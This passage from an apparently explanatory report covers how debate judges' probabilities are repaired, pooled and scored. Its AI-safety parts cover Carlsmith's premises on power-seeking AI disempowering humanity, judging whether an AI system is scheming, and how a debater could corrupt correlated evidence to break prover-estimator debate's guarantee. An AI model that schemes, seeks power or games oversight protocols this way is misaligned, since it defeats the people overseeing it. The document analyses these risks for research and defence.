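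When the only law is that the probabilities add up to 100%, the last step is easy. Mandel and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assigns 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% to the four tribes. The total is 20 points too high, so each number falls by five points, to 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. (If this made a number negative, it would become zero and the others would share the rest.)

An argument usually involves multiplication as well. Suppose a judge gives 90% to A, "the drug reduces attacks", and 80% to B, "the reduction is large enough to matter to patients", if A is true. The judge also gives 85% to A and B together, although 0.9 × 0.8 is only 72%. The nearest coherent numbers are the values of a and b that minimise

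(a − 0.9)² + (b − 0.8)² + (ab − 0.85)².

The solution is about 94% for A, 85% for B if A is true, and 80% for both. The proof by Predd and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because "B if A is true" is a conditional probability and not the probability of an event. But if organisers score that number only when A is true, the repair still lowers the total squared error in every case:

| What turns out to be true | Before repair | After repair |
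|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| A but not B | 1.373 | 1.361 |
| Not A | 1.533 | 1.528 |

The gains are tiny compared with the change in the conclusion, which ends up eight points above the product of the judge's original numbers. The result also depends on trusting all three answers equally. In Uppsala, people were more overconfident about pairs of statements than about single ones, which is a reason to trust the 85% less. If the squared difference for the 85% counts a quarter as much as each of the others, the repaired conclusion is 76% instead of 80%.

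Repairing hundreds of related answers at once can take impractically long. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* (Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that repairs small groups in turn, such as a combined statement and its two parts, then repeats the process. The total squared error never increases from one pass to the next. The method settled within ten passes and took about ten seconds on 1,598 forecasts, while an earlier method took hours. The repaired answers may still break probability laws that connect different groups.

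### How much repair helps

Osherson and Vardi tested the idea on 47 business students at Rice University, who each estimated the chances of 34 events involving share prices. Most were combined events, such as one share rising and another falling. Predd and colleagues used the faster method to repair each student's answers, and those of people in four other groups. The table shows the average Brier score and how much higher a probability people gave to events that happened than to events that didn't.

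| Subject | Brier score, before and after | Gap between true and false events, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309, 0.273 | 6, 11 points |
| Economic indicators | 0.243, 0.220 | 15, 17 points |
| First basketball game | 0.239, 0.205 | 14, 19 points |
| Second basketball game | 0.228, 0.207 | 14, 17 points |
| Houston housing and pollution | 0.318, 0.257 | 13, 21 points |

The better Brier scores aren't surprising, since the theorem guarantees an improvement for anyone who is incoherent. On share prices and housing, people still did worse after repair than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. The wider gap is more interesting because nothing guarantees it. Part of it may come from logic alone, since repair tends to lower the probability of "A and B" and raise that of "A or B", and "A and B" events happen less often.

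The intelligence analysts' estimates provide a clearer test of how much of the improvement depends on knowledge. Mandel and colleagues compared both these estimates and numbers drawn at random with the correct probabilities, which they calculated from the information in the case.

| | Average error, analysts | Average error, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 23 points | 33 points |
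| After repair | 15 points | 21 points |

Repair removed about a third of the error in both columns, so most of the analysts' gain came from bringing the total down to 100%. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the analysts after repair. Subtracting the same amount from every number leaves their order unchanged, so it can't correct an analyst who thinks the wrong tribe is most likely. Averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original.

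A judge's incoherence might also indicate how much to trust them. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment to become coherent. On general-knowledge questions, this made the combined estimates substantially more accurate than adjustment alone did. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting judges by their likely credibility also helped with nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election.

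Weighting the intelligence analysts by coherence made their average slightly less accurate than the simple average. Mandel and colleagues measured the distance from each analyst's answers to the nearest coherent set and gave the analyst a weight of e^(−5 × distance). An analyst who gave 50% to each of the four tribes was at a distance of 0.5 and got only 8% of a coherent analyst's weight. A weakness of this method is that even an analyst who gives 25% to every tribe without reading the case gets full weight. Similarly, a debate judge could get full weight by answering 50% to every subclaim and 50% to its negation.

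### A six-step argument about AI

Organisers who find an inconsistency still have to decide which of the judge's numbers is wrong. A well-known dispute about this concerns *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits the claim that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true.

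The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters for their own probabilities, which Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table gives the medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
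| Systems that won't seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% |

Other reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares, who assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to about 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says even 77% is probably too low, partly because of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

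Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this objection to Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 US election. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplied to about 2%. As *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) explains, Yudkowsky replied that each probability should assume success in the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed five stages is evidently stronger than expected, and may have much better than even odds of passing the sixth. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. People may also avoid probabilities near 100%, which makes a long argument look too weak, as the 98% cap did in the earlier example.

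Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false, which makes 5% a lower bound. (By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.) But some outcomes require many things to go a certain way, and someone estimating the outcome directly can overlook how many. As a check, Carlsmith also states the argument with three premises and in terms of avoiding catastrophe. All the versions imply a risk of about 5%, but Carlsmith adjusted the numbers to make them consistent, so their agreement is little evidence about bias. A better test would randomly assign people to judge either the three-premise or the six-premise version.

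Judges can just as easily overestimate the probability of a conclusion. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* discusses people's alleged failure to multiply the probabilities in a chain, which makes long chains seem too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* discusses how listing alternative routes to the same outcome can also make it seem too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of producing an outcome, the outcome has an 18% chance. A judge who gives each route 10% because smaller numbers feel extreme will arrive at 65%.

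Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the six premises gave a different result from estimating the risk directly. This comparison tests coherence only if both answers come from the same person. As a group, the superforecasters put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%, five times the product of their medians, but each of them could still have been coherent. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 10% and 80%, a second gives 80% and 10%, and a third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%, but the three people's own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, with a median of 8%.

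Making the probabilities consistent also can't show whether the direct estimate or the premise estimates were wrong. Suppose someone gives Carlsmith's six numbers but puts the overall risk at 20% when asked directly. The nearest coherent set of probabilities puts the risk at about 6% and changes no premise by more than about two points. Most of the adjustment is to the direct estimate because even a small change in the product would require larger changes in several premises. That doesn't mean the direct estimate was mistaken. If the person had been too cautious about every premise, as Soares suspects people are, the adjustment would discard the better number.

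### Coherent but wrong

A judge's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a judge gives 90% to each of 100 subclaims and 10% to each negation, but only 60 of the subclaims are true. The judge is 30 points too confident, yet a consistency adjustment would change nothing, because each pair of probabilities already sums to 100%. Organisers would need to know which subclaims are true to find the error, and would need a recalibration curve to correct it.

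Making a judge's probabilities consistent can also make the one probability a protocol uses less accurate. Suppose a judge gives 99% to a subclaim that is certainly true and 5% to its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 97% and 3%, which has a lower total squared error, but the error on the subclaim grows from one percentage point to three. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, an error of 1.6 points removes the honest prover's guarantee.

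Making the judge's probabilities consistent would partly answer Charlie Steiner's objection to that protocol. If a judge gives 90% to "trial C is sound" and 20% to "trial C is flawed", the repair would change these to 85% and 15%, and the estimator could match both without contradicting itself. But if the judge favours the trial only because of the positive wording, 85% may still be far too high.

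A debater who chooses the related questions can influence the result. Suppose a judge gives 70% to "trial C is sound" and 30% to "trial C is flawed". These numbers are coherent, so repair leaves them unchanged. A debater who wants the trial rejected then replaces the second statement with four, each naming a different type of flaw as the trial's most serious one. Because of the unpacking effect, the judge gives 20% to each. The five probabilities add up to 150%, so repair subtracts ten points from each, and "trial C is sound" falls to 60% even though the debater has presented no evidence.

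Organisers can prevent this by fixing the related questions before the debate, for example by always using the negation and one standard list of flaws. They should also ask the questions some time apart, because a judge who sees a subclaim and its negation together can subtract the first answer from 100% to get the second, without providing any new information.

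## Combining the probabilities of several judges

Two judges each initially think that trial C is as likely to be sound as flawed. After investigating, each puts the chance that it is sound at 70%. The combined probability should be about 84% if they relied on independent evidence, but 70% if they relied on the same evidence. Averaging their reports gives 70% in both cases.

The 84% comes from multiplying odds. Evidence that moves a judge from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by 7/3. Two independent pieces of evidence that strong multiply the odds by 49/9, to about 5.4 to 1.

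The two reports alone aren't enough to tell which case applies. An earlier proof showed that when experts give only their forecasts, no method of combining the forecasts beats following one expert at random in the worst case. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) shows that asking the experts further, carefully structured questions can overcome this limit. For a panel of debate judges, an obvious extra question is which passages each judge relied on.

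### Pooling formulas

The table applies five methods to reports of 60%, 70% and 95%. L stands for the log-odds of a report.

| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n | 75% |
| Median | The middle report | 70% |
| Mean of log-odds | (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n, converted back to a probability | 80% |
| Extremized mean of log-odds | a × (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n, converted back, here with a = 1.5 | 89% |
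| Weighted mean | w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ, here with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 70% |

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability further from one half, which happens when a is greater than 1.

Averaging log-odds gives a lot of influence to judges who are nearly certain. A single report of 100% has infinite log-odds and makes the pooled estimate 100%, so organisers who allow that answer would have to replace it with, say, 99% before pooling. The method can also produce incoherent probabilities from coherent reports. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which exactly one of three statements is true, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different statement and 25% to the other two. Averaging the log-odds gives each statement 32.5%, and the three add up to about 97%. Averaging the probabilities gives each statement one third.

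Averaging judges' log-odds for a subclaim and for its negation gives two probabilities that sum to 100%, but averaging the logarithms of their probabilities generally does not. A commenter on *Aggregating forecasts* points out that with the second method, reports of 80% and 99% for rain would produce 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain.

Weights usually come from past performance, although the previous section described weights based on coherence. Karvetski and colleagues found that a forecaster's accuracy in one season strongly predicted their overall accuracy in the next, but correlated at only about 0.13 with the accuracy of an individual forecast. Weights may therefore do little to improve the estimate for any one subclaim, and estimating them from a few checked answers adds error. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) quotes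 a 1993 conclusion by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do as well as more complex methods, or better.

### Why averaging calibrated judges makes them underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated reports is not calibrated if the judges sometimes disagree. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces related results to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995) and Hora (2004).

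Suppose the two judges assess 1,000 subclaims, half of them true, using independent evidence. Each always says 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated.

| Reports | Average | Subclaims | Number true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 70% | 290 | 245 | 84% |
| One 70%, one 30% | 50% | 420 | 210 | 50% |
| Both 30% | 30% | 290 | 45 | 16% |

When calibrated judges disagree, the average of their probabilities must be too close to 50%. Let y be 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, let p be one judge's probability for it, and let q be the panel's average. If a judge is calibrated, a share p of the subclaims given p are true, so the mean of p × y over many subclaims equals the mean of p². Averaging this over the judges shows that the mean of q × y also equals the mean of p². If q were calibrated too, the mean of q × y would equal the mean of q². But the mean of p² is larger than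 the mean of q² by the mean of (p − q)², which is positive whenever judges disagree.

The size of that disagreement also determines how underconfident the average is. The straight line that best predicts the outcome from q has a slope of

1 + (average of (p − q)²)/(variance of q),

and calibration would require a slope of 1. Here it is 1 + 0.0168/0.0232, or 1.72. The frequencies in the table run from 16% to 84% while the averages run only from 30% to 70%.

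*Forecast combinations* (2022) points out that, as a result, seeking out diverse forecasters can worsen the calibration of their averaged probabilities. Averaging still helps in the example, where it improves the Brier score from 0.21 for each judge to 0.193. Correcting the average to match the frequencies improves the score further, to 0.181.

Individual judges are often overconfident, and then the theorem doesn't apply. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* recommends dropping the highest and lowest forecasts when the crowd is so varied that its average is underconfident. If the forecasters are overconfident and similar, their average stays overconfident, and the paper suggests dropping the middle forecasts instead.

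### The case for extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes two causes of underconfident averages. The first is random error near the ends of the scale. If four judges say 98% and a fifth says 60% by mistake, the mean is 90%, and no error in the other direction could balance it because the scale stops at 100%. This cause doesn't affect the median, which is still 98%. The second cause affects the mean, the median and the mean of log-odds. Each forecaster stays closer to 50% to allow for evidence they haven't seen, but the group has seen more evidence than any one of them. If ten people start from 50% and each says 60% on the basis of independent evidence, the combined probability should be 98%.

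Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested the extremized mean of log-odds on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, this method had a better Brier score than the mean, the median and two more elaborate methods, even though the experts' forecasts didn't fit its statistical assumptions. The estimated range for the best factor a was very wide, from 1.161 to 3.921. A panel's estimate of 70% would become 73% with the lowest value and 97% with the highest.

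### When extremizing hurts

Pushing away from one half can be the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of trials have a serious flaw, and two judges with independent evidence each say there is a 30% chance that trial C has one. Both have found reasons for suspicion, and the correct combined probability is 62%. Doubling the mean log-odds gives 16%. Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore measure extremizing from the base rate, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* likewise describes it, more precisely, as a move away from a prior probability. The formula becomes

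pooled log-odds = L₀ + a × (mean log-odds − L₀),

where L₀ is the log-odds of the base rate.

Shared evidence is the other danger. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) bases a theory of extremizing on the partial information that each forecaster holds, and Lichtendahl and colleagues construct cases in which the best answer is less extreme than the average. One of these cases translates easily to drug trials. Suppose a manufacturer's share of sound trials is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the subclaim is that its next trial is sound. Two judges each check two earlier trials and apply Laplace's rule. They have one trial in common, which is sound. The first judge's other trial is also sound, but the second judge's is flawed, so they report 75% and 50%, which average 62.5%. Together they have seen two sound trials out of three, for which Laplace's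 rule gives 60%. The average is too high because it counts the shared trial twice.

A factor that worked in the past may also stop working. Unless a set of pooled forecasts was perfectly calibrated, some factor will improve its score in hindsight. The forecasting site Metaculus measured its pooled forecasts as 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident in the period that followed. A factor fitted to the early questions would probably have pushed the later forecasts too far toward 0 or 1.

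Organisers with no data can use a cautious default that Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived in 2021. They assumed that each extra forecaster adds less information than the last and that the evidence is otherwise as unhelpful as possible. Their method multiplies the average probability's distance from its starting point by 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.62 for ten, and never more than 1.73. For the two judges at 70%, this gives 76%.

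### How many judges a panel is worth

Overlap between judges can be expressed as a number of independent judges. If n judges make errors of equal variance, and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n times that of a single judge. An average of independent judges would have the same variance if their number were

n/(1 + (n − 1)c).

As n grows, this effective number approaches 1/c and never exceeds it.

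| Correlation c | 3 judges | 10 judges | 100 judges | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 50 | At most 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | At most 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | At most 2.5 |

The formula also helps to choose an extremizing factor. Suppose each judge's evidence is a signal that tends to be higher for true subclaims, with bell-curve errors of equal size and correlation c. By Bayes' rule, the best factor a then equals the effective number. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive weights of the same form from a related model. Two estimates of 70% should combine to 84% if c is 0, 76% if c is 0.5 and 70% if c is 1. Under this model, a best factor between 1.2 and 3.9 means that the crowds in the geopolitical data were equivalent to roughly one to four independent forecasters, although the factor may also have been correcting for individual miscalibration.

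Researchers have measured these correlations for model judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models compared pairs of answers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine models, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

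People may do better or worse than this. Most students gave the same wrong answer to Koriat's misleading questions with high confidence, which suggests that human errors can also be strongly correlated when someone chooses the questions to mislead.

### Correlated evidence in prover-estimator debate

The same problem arises when pieces of evidence, rather than judges, share a weakness. Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 method for producing a stable argument relies on a majority vote among independent pieces of evidence. A 2026 forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, examines what happens if the pieces aren't independent.

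Suppose each piece is wrong 10% of the time. If 100 pieces are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in 10²⁴. If they all rest on one assumption that is false 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no matter how many pieces there are. Each piece has the same error rate in both cases, so checking any single one would reveal nothing unusual.

It goes on to argue that a correlation of 0.01 caps the evidence at the equivalent of 100 independent votes. That is correct for the variance of an average, but the chance of a wrong majority depends on more than c. An inequality that the post itself uses (Cantelli's) limits this chance, for a very large number of pieces, to

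V/(V + (0.5 − 0.1)²), where V = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.9.

The limit is 0.56%. This is far higher than the failure rate of 100 independent pieces, so the effective number may make the majority vote look much safer than it is.

The post is also wrong that its example, in which all the evidence fails together, is the worst case for any given correlation. If that shared failure is the only source of error, the correlation is 1. At a correlation of 0.01, the worst case is that slightly more than half of the pieces fail together in about 0.56% of debates, and just under 10% of them fail in the rest. If all the pieces failed together instead, with independent errors the rest of the time, the same correlation would allow a wrong majority in only about 0.11% of debates, so a debater exploiting correlated evidence would do best to corrupt a bare majority of it.

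The main warning still holds after these corrections, because even a slight correlation can destroy a guarantee that was supposed to improve exponentially with more evidence. The corrections also do not affect the revised definition of stability, which allows the errors to be related in any way. The post suggests estimating the correlation from past debates and not relying on a majority vote if its upper limit is too high, but notes that a patient debater could build up a clean record first. Small correlations are also hard to measure. With fifty checked items, two sources whose errors are unrelated will often show a correlation of at least 0.1, positive or negative, by chance.

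### Discussion before reporting

Discussion can reveal whether judges relied on the same evidence, which can't be determined from their probabilities alone. If the two judges at 70% talk and find that they relied on different passages, both should move to 84%, but if they relied on the same passage, they should stay at 70%.

Discussion also changes how the judges' reports should be pooled. Once both judges have moved to 84%, each report reflects all the evidence, so the combined estimate should also be 84%. Doubling the log-odds at that point would count the evidence twice and give 97%. Judges who talk may also pass on their mistakes, which raises c, and afterwards nobody can tell from the reports how independent the judges were at the start.

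Evidence on whether discussion makes judges more accurate is mixed. Teamwork made the volunteers in the US government tournament slightly more accurate, but the small groups that discussed a debate they had all read became more confident and not more accurate. One possible explanation is that tournament teams could pool separate research, while the groups had only the debate to draw on. Debate judges who see the same passages are more like these groups. UK AISI treats the question as open, and cites 2018 research by Navajas and colleagues as a sign that discussion can have outsize effects on a group's accuracy.

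Organisers could keep the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by asking each judge for a probability and a list of the decisive passages, then letting the judges discuss the argument, then asking for a second probability. The answers given before discussion would show how much the judges' errors overlap. The probabilities given afterwards would need their own extremizing factor, probably close to 1.

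### Fitting a panel before using it

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a system that combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models. The system weighted the human forecasts by how recent they were and how skilled the forecaster was, then recalibrated to correct for overconfidence in individual forecasts and underconfidence in averaged ones.

For a debate panel, organisers could proceed as follows:

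1. Draw subclaims at random from real debates, have specialists check them, and collect every judge's report without discussion.
2. Replace reports of 0% and 100% with limits set in advance.
3. Estimate the base rate and fit the factor a in the formula above.
4. Test the pooled reports on subclaims that played no part in the fitting, and compare their Brier and logarithmic scores with those of the plain mean and the median.
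5. Repeat the process after each round of debater training.

For the fourth step, Lichtendahl and colleagues divided their data into ten parts, fitted the pooling rule to nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test once. Subclaims from the same debate should stay in the same part, or the rule would score better because it had been fitted to the same errors it was tested on.

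Estimating the factor precisely takes many checked subclaims. Lichtendahl and colleagues had data on over a million home loans and about 73,000 used cars. Suppose the two judges in the earlier table have independent evidence, so that the correct factor is 2. With fifty checked subclaims, the 95% margin of error on the estimate would be about plus or minus 1.2, so organisers couldn't rule out a factor of 1, which would mean that the second judge added nothing. With five hundred subclaims, the margin would fall to about 0.4.

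A wrong factor is harmful in prover-estimator debate. Suppose all the judges on a panel give 95% to final subclaims that are certainly true. Their average is five points too low, which is more than enough to remove the honest prover's guarantee in the earlier example. Doubling the log-odds raises the average to 99.7%, which would restore most of the guarantee. But if a debater has found a false subclaim that the whole panel mistakenly gives 95%, doubling the log-odds raises that to 99.7% too.

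## Scoring judges when the true answers are unknown

To measure calibration, organisers compare judges' probability estimates with outcomes, but many subclaims in research and policy arguments have no observable outcome. Organisers can still score judges on these subclaims, but the less a scoring method relies on known answers, the more it measures whether judges agree with each other.

### Subclaims that stay fuzzy

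Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety research. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI system is scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goal. One piece of evidence is an experiment on a different model that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A judge has to say how relevant that experiment is to the new system, and experts are likely to disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up an argument still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often that is true of the research they have in mind.

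In the drug review, there is a right answer to whether staff in trial A could foresee the next patient's treatment, even if the records are gone. Subclaims about values may have no right answer beyond what people say.

### Test questions with known answers

Organisers can include some questions whose answers they know. The best-known version is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991 for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the true value lies below it. For a calibrated expert, 5% of the true values should fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the high value.

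The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would match these percentages at least this badly by chance, as Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains. Organisers multiply it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and the product sets the expert's weight in the combined estimate. Here are three invented experts with 20 test questions each:

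| True values in the four ranges | Calibration score | Score if the 20 questions are worth only 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 0.06 |

If their ranges are equally narrow, the expert in the second row gets about 100 times the weight of the expert in the third. That is a large penalty for four more surprises, and it assumes that the test questions are independent. Calleo points out that the answers often share a cause, for example when several questions are about the same indicator in different regions, so one unexpected event can make a calibrated expert wrong about many of them. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The simplest correction for this, shown in the last column, reduces the ratio of the weights from about 100 to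 about 13.

The evidence favours Cooke's method, but less strongly than it first appears. The method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison used the method's own measure of success and the same questions that had set the weights. Eggstaff and colleagues later fitted the weights on some test questions and scored them on others. Weighting by performance still improved results across 62 studies, according to figures from Cooke reported in Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed newer data from 530 experts. Combining the experts' whole ranges with equal weights improved predictions by 46% over combining only their middle values, and weighting by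 performance raised the improvement to 65%.

Judges give a single probability for each subclaim, so organisers could use the Brier score and a recalibration curve instead of Cooke's formula, but they would need many test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements.

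The method also assumes that people judge unanswerable questions as well as they judge the test questions. This is doubtful for vague subclaims, because questions with known answers tend to be precise. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal test question has an answer that nobody knows yet but that events will soon reveal. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using tasks that specialists can check but the people under test can't, and research problems that somebody has since solved. In a debate, the debaters would have to argue over the test subclaims too, or the test would miss the errors that debaters cause.

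### Checking a random sample

Paying specialists to check a random sample of the real questions avoids the assumption that test questions resemble them. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), for example, an expert forecaster carefully checked a random sample of 100 from 1,499 automatically written questions and found three that were too flawed to have an answer. By Laplace's rule, the estimated share of such questions is 4/102, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

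The sample is misleading if specialists check only the subclaims that are easy to check. Suppose a judge gives 90% to 1,000 subclaims, of which 600 are crisp and 400 are fuzzy. If 95% of the crisp ones and 70% of the fuzzy ones are true, 85% are true overall, so the judge is five points too confident. Specialists who check only crisp subclaims will find that 95% are true and conclude that the judge is five points too cautious. If organisers recalibrate the judge's 90% to 95%, the error on the fuzzy subclaims grows from 20 points to 25.

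Drawing subclaims at random doesn't solve this if the specialists can't settle some of them. Suppose they draw 100 subclaims, find that 57 of the 60 crisp ones are true, and leave the other 40 unsettled. The share of true subclaims in the sample could then be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Organisers should report that range, because dropping the unsettled subclaims would give the same misleading 95%.

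### Correcting for an unreliable reference

Organisers may be able to afford only a quick verdict from one specialist, who is sometimes wrong. Suppose the specialist calls 20% of sound trials flawed and 20% of flawed trials sound. If judges are scored against the specialist's verdict, a judge who is 90% sure that trial C is sound does best by reporting the chance that the specialist will call it sound, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

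Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score so that honesty is best again. Let e₁ be the chance that the reference calls a true subclaim false, and e₀ the chance that it calls a false subclaim true. Let T be the judge's ordinary score for a true subclaim, and F the score for a false one. The judge then receives

[(1 − e₀) × T − e₁ × F] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the reference says "true", and

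[(1 − e₁) × F − e₀ × T] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if it says "false".

For a report of 90%, the Brier penalties are:

| Specialist's verdict | Ordinary penalty | Corrected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.01 | −0.257 |
| Flawed | 0.81 | 1.077 |

If the trial is sound, the specialist says so 80% of the time, and the judge's average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077, or 0.01. If the trial is flawed, the average is 0.81. Both averages equal the penalties the judge would get if the truth were known.

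The correction makes scores much noisier. For a calibrated judge who says 90%, organisers need about six times as many subclaims to measure the average score as precisely as they could if they knew the true answers. If both error rates are 40%, they need about 68 times as many.

The assumed error rates also have to be right. The peer reviewers described earlier caught only about 29% of planted errors, so they would often pass a flawed trial. Suppose such reviewers never fault a sound trial, but the organisers assume error rates of 20% in both directions. A judge who is 70% sure that a trial is sound would get the best expected score by reporting 100%.

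Liu and Chen can also estimate the error rates without known answers, by using other judges as the reference. They count how often one judge says yes, how often two judges say yes about the same subclaim, and how often three do. If the judges make their mistakes independently, and the organisers know whether more than half of the subclaims are true, these three numbers determine the error rates. On seven sets of human judgements, the resulting scores ranked people's answers much as scores based on the true answers did. They also came close to the true average Brier scores in a large forecasting competition. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using this approach for forecasts of whether published studies will replicate, which are checked by running the studies again.

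### Scoring judges against one another

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways to reward people for answering honestly when nobody can verify their answers. The simplest pays two people when their answers match, which discourages them from using special knowledge. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

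Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, pays people according to how well their answers predict other people's answers. Suppose 70% of trials are sound, and each judge independently accepts 90% of the sound trials and 40% of the flawed ones. If a judge finds nothing wrong with a trial, there is an 82% chance that another judge will accept it. If the judge finds a flaw, the chance is 54%. The organisers therefore treat an answer of "sound" as an 82% forecast that another judge will accept the trial, and "flawed" as a 54% forecast. They then use the Brier score to compare the forecast with the answer of another judge drawn at random. A judge who has found a flaw expects a penalty of 0.25 for reporting it and 0.33 for hiding it.

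But honesty is best only if the other judges are honest. If all the judges accept every trial without reading it, each gets a penalty of 0.03, compared with an average of 0.17 when everyone is honest. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues, players quickly coordinated on untruthful answers that paid more, and people who received a fixed payment were more honest. Lehmann notes that coordinating was unusually easy in this game because people played many rounds and could see what each combination of answers paid.

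Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require organisers to know how common each answer usually is. Each judge gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, which is a geometric average of the judges' predictions. Judges also earn something for accurate predictions. Suppose only 40% of judges notice the flaw in trial C. As in the peer prediction example, those judges predict that 46% will say "flawed", and the rest predict 18%. "Flawed" is then more common than predicted and scores +0.42, while "sound" scores −0.15. The truth serum can therefore reward a minority who know something, which paying for matching answers can't do.

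The truth serum needs many judges, though later versions work with a few. It also assumes that the judges started with the same beliefs, and they can again earn more by colluding. In most experiments Lehmann reviews, researchers didn't explain the formula and simply told people that honesty would pay. This seems to make answers more honest. In one study, people asked how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, those told that honesty paid said 47%, and those who actually had to donate gave 44%. This is evidence that the announcement works, but it doesn't test the formula, and the announcement is true only if the formula's assumptions hold.

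### Reciprocal scoring

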